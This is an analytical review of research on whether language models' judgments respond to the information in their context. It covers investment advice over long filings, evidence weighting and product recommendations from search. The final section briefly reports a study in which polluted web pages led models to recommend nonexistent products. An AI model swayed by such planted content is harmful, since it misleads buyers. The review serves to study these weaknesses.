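But language models do not treat the weight of evidence as the ideal observer does. Li and colleagues tested nine models with between 8 and 397 billion parameters. Sixty-four tosses should count as 64 observations in any format. When the tosses were listed one by one, the models treated them as 20 to 53 observations, depending on the model. When the tosses were summarised as totals, the range was 9 to 151. When a reasoning step first wrote the totals into the context, the range was 58 to 67 for either format. So a passage can change how confident a model is in an answer, but the size of that change may depend more on the passage's format than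 on the evidence in it.

### Tests that are too noisy

Suppose the notice lowers the chance that the assistant recommends the H2 from 70% to 60%, and we run each version 20 times. On average, the assistant will recommend it 14 times without the notice and 12 times with it, but the standard error of the difference is 15 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point effect. We will often see no difference, or one in the wrong direction. We would need about 350 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

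In the version of Lewis's theory for partly random outcomes, an event depends on a cause if the event would have been much less likely without the cause. One rerun that gives the same answer provides little evidence of how likely that answer was.

Besides enough runs, a tester needs evidence that the test can detect an effect when there is one, because a null result from a test that has never detected anything is uninformative. Liu and Liu treat a null result in a long document as a loss of influence only because the same procedure found clear effects for the same companies in shorter documents.

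### Information that deserves little weight

The school's recall notice covers only older heaters, so an assistant that considered the notice and set it aside might give the same advice it would have given without the notice. A removal test would then show no change in the advice, just as it would if the assistant had ignored the notice.

A notice that recalled every H2 would distinguish the two assistants. Testing several versions of increasing severity also shows how bad the news has to be before the advice changes. Liu and Liu wrote seven such versions of each company's disclosure, from nearly harmless to close to default.

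Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, show why a tester needs to include severe versions of the evidence. They gave a model intensive-care records and asked for the probability that the patient would need invasive ventilation within 24 hours. They kept the earlier record and the model's previous estimate fixed and changed only the new evidence about the patient's breathing. Slightly, moderately and strongly worse evidence raised the estimate by an average of 16, 31 and 45 percentage points. Neutral evidence did not change it, and redundant evidence moved it by an average of 0.74 points. Someone who tested only neutral and redundant evidence might have concluded that the model ignored new evidence.

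An estimate can move in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Matched improvements in the patient's breathing lowered the estimate by only 12, 19 and 26 points. On the real records, the model could barely tell which patients would need ventilation, scoring 0.545 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity to evidence is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a model's judgment.

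To say that a model gave a piece of information too little weight, we need a standard for how much weight it deserved. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found a setting where probability theory supplies one. They asked multiple-choice questions with four options and added a hint that some source thought the answer was X. Suppose the source is right with probability *r*, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If X is correct, the source names it with probability *r*. If X is wrong, the source names it with probability (1 − r) ÷ 3. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, then gives:

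new odds of X = old odds of X × 3r ÷ (1 − r)

If the model gives X a 40% chance and the source is right 70% of the time, the hint should multiply the odds by seven, which raises the chance to 82%. If the source is right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, the factor is one and the chance should stay at 40%, so a null result is the correct response to the hint.

Small versions of Qwen and Gemma, with around two billion parameters, failed this test. They moved towards the hinted answer even when the prompt put the source's accuracy at 25% or zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89 in log-odds, but it increased it by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. When the hint came from the user's dog, the average shift was at least 2 in log-odds, enough to raise an answer's probability from 40% to about 83%. Guo and colleagues also put hints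 inside a mock retrieved page with a warning not to trust them. The warning reduced the effect but did not remove it.

These models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial assistants, because running up to 500 samples of each question made larger ones too expensive to test. The method matters more here than the particular numbers. Guo and colleagues fixed the right answer in advance, so they could count a change as an error.

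*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two ways a model can mishandle an unreliable source. It can misjudge the source's reliability, or judge it correctly but fail to act on that judgment. How far models' answers moved had a correlation of only 0.089 with the sources' actual reliability, compared with 0.46 with the models' own reliability ratings. The ratings thus had some bearing on the answers, but they were often wrong.

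Apparent discounting can also be easy to reverse. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models favour some kinds of source over others when retrieved documents conflict, but that repeating the less credible source's claim can reverse the preference. If an assistant dismisses an anonymous post about the H2 but accepts it when the post appears twice, the assistant probably wasn't weighing credibility in the first place.

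No formula gives the right weight for a disclosure such as a heater recall or a lawsuit against a company. A tester could ask experts to set an acceptable range before running the test. Liu and Liu avoid needing an exact standard by keeping all the information about a company fixed and adding only unrelated text. The disclosure deserves the same weight in the long document as in the short one, so rational discounting cannot explain a fall in its effect. Liu and Liu argue that we should judge an AI analyst by whether meaningful changes in its information produce "appropriate changes in its judgment".

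### When the answer does change

Likewise, if adding a passage changes the answer, that does not show that the model used the information in the passage. The model may have responded only to having more text in its context.

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested five models with between 360 million and 8 billion parameters under four conditions: no retrieval, a keyword search, a "dense" search that matches passages by meaning, and an "oracle" that put a passage containing the answer at the top of the results. The dense search returned the answer among its top five passages for only 16% of questions. The main comparison used the four smaller models and 756 questions for which an oracle passage existed.

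Pandey first found the questions that each model could answer without retrieval, then added passages and counted how many of those correct answers disappeared.

| Model size | Known answers lost with noisy passages | Known answers lost with oracle passages | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64% | 57% | 0.26 |
| 3 billion | 54% | 46% | 0.07 |
| 7 billion | 51% | 42% | 0.003 |

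The 360-million-parameter model lost all of its known answers in both conditions, but it had only 11. Pandey concludes that for models up to 3 billion parameters, the presence of extra text causes the loss, whatever the text's quality.

The table supports a weaker conclusion. Oracle passages did less damage than noisy ones at all three model sizes, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The difference was significant only at 7 billion parameters, but that model could answer about twice as many questions alone as the 1.5-billion one, so its comparison was more precise. Pandey's finding of no significant difference in the smaller models is a null result from a fairly imprecise test. The content of the passages also mattered for questions the models could not answer alone. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got 10% of these right with oracle passages and 4.6% with noisy ones.

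Still, most of the losses occurred whichever kind of passage the models were given, so a large part of the change can't have come from passages lacking the answer. Some of the change was not a loss of knowledge either. Pandey required an exact match, which marks "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" as wrong. The standard prompt told the models to answer from the context, and some replied that the context did not contain the answer. The local models were also compressed versions of models that are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

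This is another reason to compare a passage with neutral text of the same length. A tester can also check whether the answer becomes more consistent with the passage.

### What a null result supports

On its own, a null result supports only the claim that, for a given question and set of other sources, replacing one passage with another changed the output by less than the test could detect. It does not show that the model failed to read the passage or that the passage played no part in its processing.

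A better test can support a much stronger claim. Suppose the recall is too recent for the assistant to know about from training, and we remove or rewrite every mention of it at once. Suppose too that the test can detect a five-point change in the H2's rating, and has done so when we altered the price. If the rating stays the same even when the notice recalls every H2 ever sold, discounting is no longer a reasonable explanation. The purchasing manager can then conclude that the assistant neglects the recall when it makes this recommendation. Researchers could still investigate whether the notice left some trace inside the model, but finding one would not make the advice any safer to follow.

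## Does a fact the model can recite change its investment recommendation?

Liu and Liu tested whether bad news about a company changes a language model's advice to buy, hold or sell its shares. They took the annual reports of twelve US companies and wrote one risk disclosure for each, such as a lawsuit settlement or a debt covenant that the company was close to breaching. Every disclosure contained exact amounts so that they could check the model's answer to a recall question.

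An invented fact can contradict the rest of a filing, so the researchers checked each one against the financial statements, notes, legal proceedings and audit report, and discarded any that would have required a change elsewhere. This made the comparison clean but limited the test to risks that fit in a single paragraph, while serious trouble at a real company usually appears in several parts of a filing.

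Liu and Liu condensed each company's information into a short "mini-filing", then added accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company. This kept the company's own information fixed while the context grew from 2,000 tokens to 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so the longest version is about as long as a novel. At each length, they measured the disclosure's effect against the five neutral replacements.

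### The effect fades but recall does not

The main model was the nine-billion-parameter base version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. A base model has learned to continue text but has not had the post-training that turns it into an assistant. The disclosure raised the probability of a "sell" recommendation by 3.2 percentage points at 2,000 tokens, 0.5 at 8,000, 0.1 at 32,000 and 0.4 at 128,000.

At the two longest lengths, the effect was no larger than the noise floor set by irrelevant paragraphs. At 128,000 tokens, the effect was 0.4 points and its 95% confidence interval just excluded zero, so a tester without a noise floor might have reported a small remaining influence. But the p-value against the irrelevant paragraphs was 0.95, which means that such paragraphs routinely have an effect that large.

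In separate calls, the model passed the recall question for all twelve companies at every length, and it never reported finding a disclosure that the researchers had removed. The same pattern appeared when Liu and Liu reworded the judgment to ask whether a credit-rating downgrade was likely. The disclosure's effect fell from 4.1 points to 0.3 with the added text before the company's material, and from 4.9 to 0.6 with the added text after it.

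The largest of these effects, a shift of 3.2 points at 2,000 tokens, is modest. It would change the most likely recommendation only for a company already near the cutoff between two recommendations, so the disclosure did not often change that recommendation.

It is also unclear from the model's behaviour alone what kind of failure occurred. Since only the recall question names the issue, the model may have failed to weigh the covenant in its recommendation, or it may never have identified the covenant as relevant. In the accounting framework that Liu and Liu borrow, the second failure is closer to a lack of awareness than to a failure of integration. A later section covers their experiments on the model's internals, which bear on this question.

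### Seven degrees of bad news

A single disclosure tests only one level of severity, so Liu and Liu ran the seven graded versions of each disclosure (their severity ladder) at both 2,000 and 128,000 tokens.

In 2,000-token documents, the base model gave a higher sell probability for the worst version of the disclosure (near-default) than for the mildest (nearly harmless) for all twelve companies. The gap averaged 23 percentage points, about seven times the original disclosure's 3.2-point effect. At 128,000 tokens, the gap was only 4 points, a 5.6-fold reduction before rounding. That is about the same as the original disclosure's effect in the short document.

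The model could still mostly put the versions in order. Among the 21 possible pairs of the seven versions, the share in which the worse version got the higher sell probability fell from 0.93 to 0.79. Guessing would give 0.5.

This result complicates the paper's claim that a system's judgments can "ignore information they demonstrably retrieve". A model that orders 79% of the pairs correctly is responding to what the disclosure says, but the response is too small to detect in the test with a single, moderate disclosure. It is more accurate to say that the disclosure loses most of its effect on the judgment. This distinction may not matter much to an investor, because a near-default that moves the sell probability by 4 points will rarely change the advice.

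### Is the problem length, or what the extra text contains?

The disclosure can be further from the question in a longer document, so Liu and Liu tested distance and total length separately. In an 8,000-token context, moving the disclosure from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question changed its effect by less than 0.01 points. Keeping it 1,000 tokens before the question and lengthening the context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered its effect by 0.8 points (p = 0.03). At 32,000 tokens and above, the disclosure had no detectable effect at any distance. Repeating it helped only a little. Four mentions at 128,000 tokens had less than a third of the effect of one mention at 2,000.

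Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, had already found something similar for questions with right answers. They put a problem at the start of the context, the question at the end, and essays in between. With 30,000 tokens of context, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B could recite the problem and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice items, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers masked the extra text, which hid it from the model but kept the problem and question equally far apart. They concluded that a longer context hurts performance even when nothing distracts the model.

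In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) disputes the masking evidence. The task was to find a four-digit code in up to 32,000 tokens of other text. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, masking the extra text lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy. The masking itself therefore seems to have caused the drop, probably by creating gaps that the model never encountered in training. Competing information did lower accuracy, which fell to between 11% and 21% when the extra text consisted of sentences in the same format, some of them giving a different code for the same item.

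The models were small and the task was recall, and Yinuo Liu leaves open whether length harms reasoning. So the result doesn't contradict Liu and Liu, who also found that unrelated text left recall intact. But it raises the possibility that some of their filler, accounting and legal prose like that in real filings, competed with the disclosure even though it concerned other matters.

One of their tests suggests that competition from similar text matters for some models. They replaced the unrelated filler with other companies' disclosures of similar risks and asked a commercial model for the probability that the company would default within a year. At 2,000 tokens, the effect of the company's own disclosure fell from 5.5 points to 3.7. At 8,000 tokens it was −4.3, meaning that the disclosure lowered the model's estimate of default risk. The base Qwen model showed no such difference between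 the two kinds of filler. Real annual reports have long sections of similar-sounding risks, so the similar filler may be more realistic.

### Other models, and one that does not fit

The effect also declined in models from Meta and Google. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of a "sell" recommendation when the added text comes before the company's material.

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
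|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, base | +3.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.6 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | +4.7 | +1.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +10.5 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +3.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, post-trained | −1.8 | −5.1 | −4.7 | −3.0 |

When each company is compared with itself at 2,000 and 128,000 tokens, the declines for Llama and Gemma are unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001 and 0.035). The evidence on recall is weaker for these two models because they reported a risk disclosure in 5% to 25% of filings that did not contain one, so some of their correct answers may have been lucky. Liu and Liu measured the effect of an irrelevant paragraph only for the base Qwen model and the commercial one. For the other models, we know whether an effect differed from zero but not whether it exceeded this noise floor.

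Liu and Liu say they have no explanation for the last row of the table. When the added text came first, the disclosure made the post-trained Qwen model 3 to 5 points less likely to recommend selling in the longer contexts, but when the added text came last, the same disclosure made it 0.9 to 1.9 points more likely to do so at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The model did respond to the severity of risk at 2,000 tokens, where its severity range was 42 points, nearly twice that of the base version.

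The row that the paper treats as an anomaly matters more than that word suggests. The paper uses the base model, which it acknowledges nobody deploys, because the tools for studying its internals existed only for base models. The version closer to what people use still responded to the disclosure by several points, but the direction depended on the document's layout. A user would probably be worse off with that than with a model that simply ignored the disclosure.

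### The commercial model

The commercial model was Alibaba's qwen3.8-max. When the added text came first, the disclosure raised its stated chance of default by 6.06 percentage points at 2,000 tokens, 3.79 at 8,000, 4.59 at 32,000 and 3.15 at 128,000. The completeness of its answers to the recall question barely changed, falling from 0.77 to 0.74.

Liu and Liu find that the effect differs from zero at every length. It also clearly exceeds the effect of an irrelevant paragraph up to 32,000 tokens, but not at 128,000 (p = 0.11). When the added text came last, that difference was already doubtful at 32,000 tokens (p = 0.10).

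Neither test shows that the effect declined, because an effect can be significant at one length and not at another without the two being reliably different. The direct comparison is each company's effect at 2,000 tokens minus its effect at 128,000. Averaged over both positions of the added text, that decline was 2.47 points, with a 95% interval from −0.65 to 6.13 (p = 0.20), so the data are compatible with this model losing most of the effect or none of it. Four of the twelve companies showed no decline. Liu and Liu report this and say that readers should treat the curve as a pattern in the estimates. Their abstract has the firmer claim that more capable models postpone the gap but do not eliminate it.

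A model's stated probability of default can also change separately from its recommendation. Liu and Liu asked Google's low-cost Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for both. As the input grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the disclosure's effect on how often the model recommended selling fell from 16.5 percentage points to 4.2. Its effect on the stated probability of default hardly changed, from 5.7 points to 5.3. If they had asked only for the probability, they would have seen almost no loss at 32,000 tokens.

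Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, also found a gap between models' estimates and their choices. Models chose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing an image unrelated to the payoffs. Pleasant images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but had little effect on the models' estimates of whether the risky asset was good, which stayed close to what probability theory recommends. A sound estimate therefore doesn't guarantee a choice that follows from it, so a tester who cares about the choice has to measure it directly.

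### Disclosures that companies really made

Condensed filings with paragraphs written for the test differ from what an investor would upload. To make the test more realistic, Liu and Liu first inserted the disclosures they had written into the twelve companies' complete annual reports. The base model's recall answers were 93% complete, and the disclosures lowered its sell probability by 0.4 points.

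They then removed real disclosures from twenty other filings and measured the effect in both the full filing and an excerpt of about 2,000 tokens. For the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the disclosure raised the sell probability by 3.7 points in the excerpt and by 0.0 in the full filing, even though the model passed the recall question on all twenty full filings.

The full-filing result is precise, with an interval of only 0.3 points either side of zero, but the excerpt result's interval runs from −0.3 to 7.9 points, so the disclosures may have had no effect even in the short version. Some of the twenty disclosures were not clearly bad news, because a settlement can also end the uncertainty of a lawsuit. Among the sixteen that the researchers had labelled as plainly adverse before they ran this model, the effect was 4.2 points and the interval just excluded zero. The smaller base model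 did not respond to the real disclosures in either version, so the evidence for an effect comes from one model. Liu and Liu call this part of the work exploratory.

A complete filing also contains much more about the same company than an excerpt does, a difficulty the main experiment was built to avoid. A model that reads about strong cash flow and a new credit line has good reason to give one covenant less weight, so part of the fall could be sensible discounting. The 27-billion-parameter model's other results make this concern more than theoretical. At 128,000 tokens, it kept an effect of 3.4 points with unrelated padding but none in real filings. Either the real disclosures were harder to use or the rest of the company's information outweighed them, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

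Still, an average effect of exactly zero is hard to explain by discounting alone, because sensible discounting should leave some effect, at least for the worst disclosures. Running a version of the severity ladder in complete filings would help test this explanation, since a near-default ought to affect the recommendation however much else the filing contains.

### Advice that neglects facts in a short profile

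Liu and Liu's argument is about long documents, but a fact can have little influence in a short one too. For *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) generated 1,000 fictional investors whose age, income, savings, risk tolerance, investment horizon and other features varied almost independently of one another. They asked four OpenAI models to build each investor a portfolio from twenty products, then fitted simple statistical models to find which features predicted the advice.

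For most of the models, the investor's self-reported risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. These models recommended shares to aggressive investors and bonds to conservative ones, and income made very little difference. Ross and Lo summarise this with a concentration score, which is the sum of the squares of each feature's share of the weight. A score of 1 means one feature has all the weight. If risk tolerance had 88% of the weight, it would contribute 0.77 by itself. The older GPT-4o scored 0.78 for its allocation to shares. The GPT-5.4 models were less concentrated overall, and the full-size GPT-5.4 spread its weight most widely.

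Ross and Lo accept that risk tolerance should matter a great deal and that no formula gives the right weight for income. They claim only that no suitable rule for investment advice could depend almost entirely on one questionnaire answer.

Ross and Lo also ran a version in which the models had to search the web before answering. For GPT-4o, this reduced the concentration score by 65% for cash and 45% for tax-advantaged accounts, but raised it by 16% for shares. The changes were smaller for the GPT-5.4 models, whose portfolios also became more alike from one client to the next. Ross and Lo suggest that searching drew the recommendations towards the same set of current products. If so, the search influenced the advice, partly by making it depend less on the client's own details.

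Other experiments changed the evidence about the investment itself. In *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025), a study of bias in investment analysis, most models gave up an initial preference less than 60% of the time, even when the counter-evidence was very strong. *Profit Mirage* (2025) altered the inputs to trading agents built on GPT-4o for ten large technology-related stocks between January 2022 and June 2023. One agent, FinMem, left 82% of its predictions unchanged, which the study attributes to memorised patterns. Both studies counted only reversals or changed predictions, so these results don't show any smaller shifts towards the new evidence.

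### Does greater capability close the gap?

Liu and Liu conclude that more capable models keep using a disclosure in longer documents, but that they too stop using it once the document is long enough. Their main evidence is that the disclosure had about the same effect on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at 128,000 tokens as on the nine-billion-parameter base model at 2,000.

The larger model lost three-quarters of its effect between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, the same range in which the smaller one lost most of its own. After that, the larger model's effect stayed roughly level, and at 128,000 tokens it was still about a third of the original. The larger model started with a much bigger effect and kept a larger share of it, but its decline didn't come later, so "postpone" doesn't describe the numbers very well. Greater capability seems to have reduced the gap in this comparison, although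 it includes very few models, and the post-trained nine-billion-parameter model between these two behaved differently.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the cheaper models, also began to lose recall. It passed the recall question for all twelve companies at 2,000 tokens but only seven at 32,000 and 128,000. The best model in the study, qwen3.8-max, kept 88% of its severity range at 128,000 tokens (31.5 percentage points, down from 35.8), while the base Qwen model kept less than a fifth. This result and the unresolved decline in qwen3.8-max's response to the single disclosure leave open the possibility that it had only a small gap.

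*MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that some models have no gap on an easier task. The task used phrases with a familiar figurative meaning. The context might begin with a warehouse that stores sacks of beans, continue with up to 128,000 tokens of neutral text, and end with "Riley spilled the beans". The model had to say whether Riley revealed a secret or dropped some beans. The researchers also asked it to identify the opening scene, and tested which meaning it chose when they removed that scene.

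In some cases, the model's default choice was wrong and only the opening scene could correct it. All eight models identified the scene at least 98.9% of the time, but DeepSeek V4 Pro changed to the right meaning in only 81% of these cases, and four other models did so in 87% to 94%. Qwen3.6-Plus, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1 did so every time, at every length. Length doesn't mainly explain DeepSeek V4 Pro's errors, since its accuracy at 128,000 tokens (88%) was close to its average over all lengths (89%).

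He and colleagues switched off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, for the five models that showed a gap. They left the three models with perfect scores on their providers' default settings. The difference in scores could therefore come from the models, the reasoning or both. The researchers list the effect of extended reasoning as a question for future work.

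An error-free score on one long-context task is also a poor guide to performance on harder ones. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, asked models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to find sequences of words in lists of about 128,000 tokens. The models did well on several simple versions, but accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers added near-matches or required more checking, without making the lists longer. In one pair of tasks, the list contained only one correct sequence, so the right answer was the same whether the models were asked for any correct sequence or for all of them. Most models did much worse when asked for all, although Opus 4.6 improved. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 fell as contexts grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.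 Both studies measure only accuracy, so they can't show whether the models failed to recall the information or failed to use it.

None of these experiments included the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and Liu and Liu describe their paper as a very preliminary draft. It tests twelve companies, which is enough to establish a large decline in a small model but too few to rule out a moderate decline in a better one, as the wide interval for qwen3.8-max shows. Longer padding alone will also not be enough to test newer models, because a model that gives a covenant its full weight amid 128,000 tokens of unrelated prose might still give it less weight among twenty other companies' covenants.

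## Do product recommendations follow what the search returned?

An annual report concerns one company, so Liu and Liu could test whether a single disclosure changed the investment advice. A shopping assistant's search returns many competing products, and the assistant can recommend only a few, so it can reasonably leave out a product that the search returned. It can also recommend a product that the search did not return if the model knows the brand from training.

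### An audit of 37,000 runs

*Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 37,000 runs in which models with web search answered 215 buying questions. All four researchers work for Unusual, a company that sells marketing for AI assistants, and the paper advises brands on how to get recommended. The main models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each tested at low and high reasoning effort.

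The researchers listed 533 brands in five groups, from category leaders such as Salesforce down to small regional firms. The search record consisted of the model's queries and the addresses, titles and snippets of the results. For every brand in the same sector as the question, they put each run into one of four classes:

- **Not retrieved:** the brand appears in neither the search record nor the answer.
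- **Retrieved but unmentioned:** it appears in the search record but not in the answer.
- **Mentioned:** the answer names the brand without recommending it.
- **Recommended:** two language models acting as judges both find that the answer recommends it.

A brand "surfaced" if it appeared in either the search record or the answer. The table shows how often the models recommended a brand when it surfaced.

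| Model and reasoning effort | Category leaders | Established challengers | Regional brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | 29% | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high | 25% | 37% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 41% | 52% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 40% | 47% | 13% |

So even the leaders were recommended less than half the time. This is not a failure in itself, because the models name many more brands than they recommend. On a subset of 50 questions, GPT-5.4 mini at low effort named an average of 7.7 brands per answer and recommended 3.3, so it would have recommended only 43% of them even if all had been equally good. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the averages were 13.5 and 4.8, or 35%.

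Some of the losing brands also didn't suit the buyer. The audit treats a brand as relevant whenever it's in the same sector as the question, so an American payroll service counts as a losing brand when a small British firm asks for payroll software. The strict rule for recommendations lowers the rates too. The two judges agreed on only about two-thirds of the brands that at least one of them considered recommended.

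Jack and colleagues interpret a retrieved brand's absence from the answer as a lack of "compellingness", and a mention without a recommendation as a problem of "positioning". A marketing company could offer to fix either problem. But they also say that their classes describe only the record of the run, and that a brand may go unmentioned because the list was full or the product was unsuitable. They did not test the marketing interpretation, which would require publishing new pages about some brands and comparing the results with those for similar brands left alone.

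### Recommendations with no trace in the log

A companion study, *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026), counted how often models recommended a brand that appeared nowhere in the search record. Such brands made up 43% to 52% of the recommendations from Anthropic's models and 8% to 29% of those from OpenAI's. The abstract describes these recommendations as "from priors", meaning from what the model learned in training.

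The paper's method section states more carefully that a high share is consistent with reliance on memory but does not establish it. The researchers did not log the text of the pages that the models opened, so they would miss a brand named only halfway down a comparison article. They would also miss a brand that a source calls by another name. Anthropic's search tool also encrypts the full content of its results, so part of the gap between the two companies' models could come from differences in what their logs contain.

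It is uncertain how much the missing page text matters, but Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) provide some evidence in *The Popular Get More Popular*. They asked three commercial systems Italian shopping questions about insurance, travel, fashion and sport, then searched the text of the returned sources for every brand in the answers. They found the name in at least one source for 95.5% of GPT-5.5's brand mentions and 97.3% of those by Perplexity's Sonar. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figure was 60.9%, and they could not check another 24.9% because some sources were unreadable. These are different models and questions, but the results make it plausible that a log of titles and snippets misses many brands that the model did read about.

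The opposite mistake is also possible, because the model itself can put a brand's name in the log. Jack and colleagues count a brand as traced if the model typed its name into a query. In 50 runs of GPT-5.4 mini at low effort, they found 110 recommendations of brands that the model had named in a query. In 78 of these cases, the name was already in the first batch of searches. They take this as evidence that OpenAI's models rely on retrieval.

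It seems to me closer to evidence for the other view.

The model writes its first queries before it receives any results, so a brand name in them must come from the user's question or from training. Monaco and colleagues draw the same conclusion from GPT-5.5, which also names brands in its first queries. For travel questions, the first search already included the brand's name in 45% of mentions of the most popular fifth of brands, compared with 7% for the least popular fifth.

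### Changing or removing the search

Monaco and colleagues also ran every question with search switched on and off, collecting 19,200 answers. A brand that people look up on Google ten times as often as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 without search and 0.89 more with it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.07, so search did almost nothing to reduce the systems' preference for popular brands.

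Search may still have changed the recommendations. The result is an average over more than a thousand brands, and it would be the same if search had replaced half the brands in every answer with equally popular ones. Gemini also searched in only 44% of the runs in which it could, which makes any effect of search look smaller in its comparison.

Another of their results suggests that search did affect which brands appeared. When two answers to the same question came from more similar queries, they named more similar brands, even when the researchers removed brand names from the queries before comparing them. The researchers had predicted that they would find no relation. But this is a correlation, and differences in how the model interpreted the buyer's needs from run to run could have changed both the queries and the brands.

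In the 37,000-run audit, Jack and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's own search tool with Exa, another search service. They measured overlap as the number of brands on both recommendation lists divided by the number on either. Overlap was 0.83 for category leaders and 0.50 for regional brands, as we would expect if the model needs search mainly for brands it knows less well. However, when the same question is rerun with no changes, the lists overlap by only 0.50 to 0.61 across all brands. Without a rerun figure for each group, we can't tell how much of the difference the new search service caused.

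### Changing the products' details

Other experiments put the product information directly into the context and vary it. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products. Each list had one product from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients, the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials.

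The researchers then paired the real product with a single invented rival and improved the rival in steps. With identical details, the rival won about 5% of the time. A rating 0.1 stars higher raised this to 64%, and the smallest price cut they tested raised it to 67%. The effect varied by model. With the 0.1-star lead, the rival won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude, where larger rating leads never raised it much above 43%. The paper's conclusion that the real brand's dominance disappears with a tiny disadvantage therefore does not hold for every model.

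Another experiment, with 14,395 trials, simultaneously varied the brand (real or invented), the product's attributes (good, medium or poor) and its place in the list. The attributes explained 82.4% of the variation in the models' rankings, list position explained 6.5%, and brand explained 1.2%.

These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. Good products ranked first on average and poor ones close to tenth, whatever the brand, so the brand could make little difference to their rank. Among medium products, the real brand ranked 1.5 on average and the invented ones 5.6. In the first experiment, where the attributes did not vary, the brand decided every choice. The 1.2% therefore means only that brands matter little to these models when the products differ greatly in other ways.

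*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found similarly strong responses to price and ratings in more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. OpenAI's o4-mini was 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it had the higher rating, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was 93 points more likely to choose the cheaper one. When the products had the same price and rating, the price effects largely vanished, as they should.

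Monaco and colleagues tested the influence of the name more directly by giving four models five product pages to rank and changing only the names on one of them. That page had an average rank of 3.21 under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one, which is 0.44 places lower. Under a less popular real brand, it ranked 0.19 places above the invented one. A more popular real brand did not do significantly better than the less popular one. Whether a brand is familiar to the model seems to matter more than how popular it is, at least once the page is in the context.

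They also rewrote the page in three styles meant to attract AI systems, without changing any facts. This moved the product by only about 0.02 places, which is the right response, since the product was the same. Chu and Hou added new claims. When they gave the invented rival a made-up clinical trial and kept everything else equal, it won 73% of the time, but it won only 12% of the time with claims of limited stock. The models responded to what looked like evidence and often accepted it, though they had no way to check it.

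None of these experiments involved a live search. In a small follow-up, Chu and Hou added a simple retrieval step, in which software passed the models the products whose descriptions best matched the request. The real brand usually matched poorly. It was never included when the software passed on only five products, and the models never recommended it. They recommended it every time when the software passed on all ten. The models had to answer with a letter from the list, so they could not have chosen a missing product, and the result is not strong evidence that retrieval controls the recommendation. A shopping assistant that answers freely can still name a brand its search did not return.

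### Products the model would not have named

A closed-book run shows what a model recommends when it has no documents and can name any product. *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) used one as a control, comparing two models' recommendations for wireless earbuds with and without a set of 40 documents. The study tracked a pair from Edifier, a less familiar brand. With the ordinary documents, GPT-4o mini put the pair in its top two in 17% of 100 runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 14%. Without documents, neither model recommended it in any of 100 runs.

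The documents must therefore account for nearly all of the Edifier recommendations, although the control doesn't show which documents or details mattered. The same comparison would be much less informative for Apple's AirPods, because GPT-4o mini put them in its top two in every run even without documents.

A further test uses invented products, which a model cannot know from training. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) found that altered web content could lead all twelve models they tested to recommend products that do not exist. The models named the fake products in none of 275 checks with the original pages and in 0.3% of 1,680 with no pages. The altered content clearly made the recommendations worse.

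The effect was weaker in categories where the models already agreed on which real brands to recommend, such as phones, and stronger for restaurants and food supplements. A model's prior knowledge can therefore protect a buyer from a bad page, but the invented brands' lower rankings suggest that it can also put a good new product at a disadvantage. So we can't judge an assistant simply by how readily its recommendations follow its search results.

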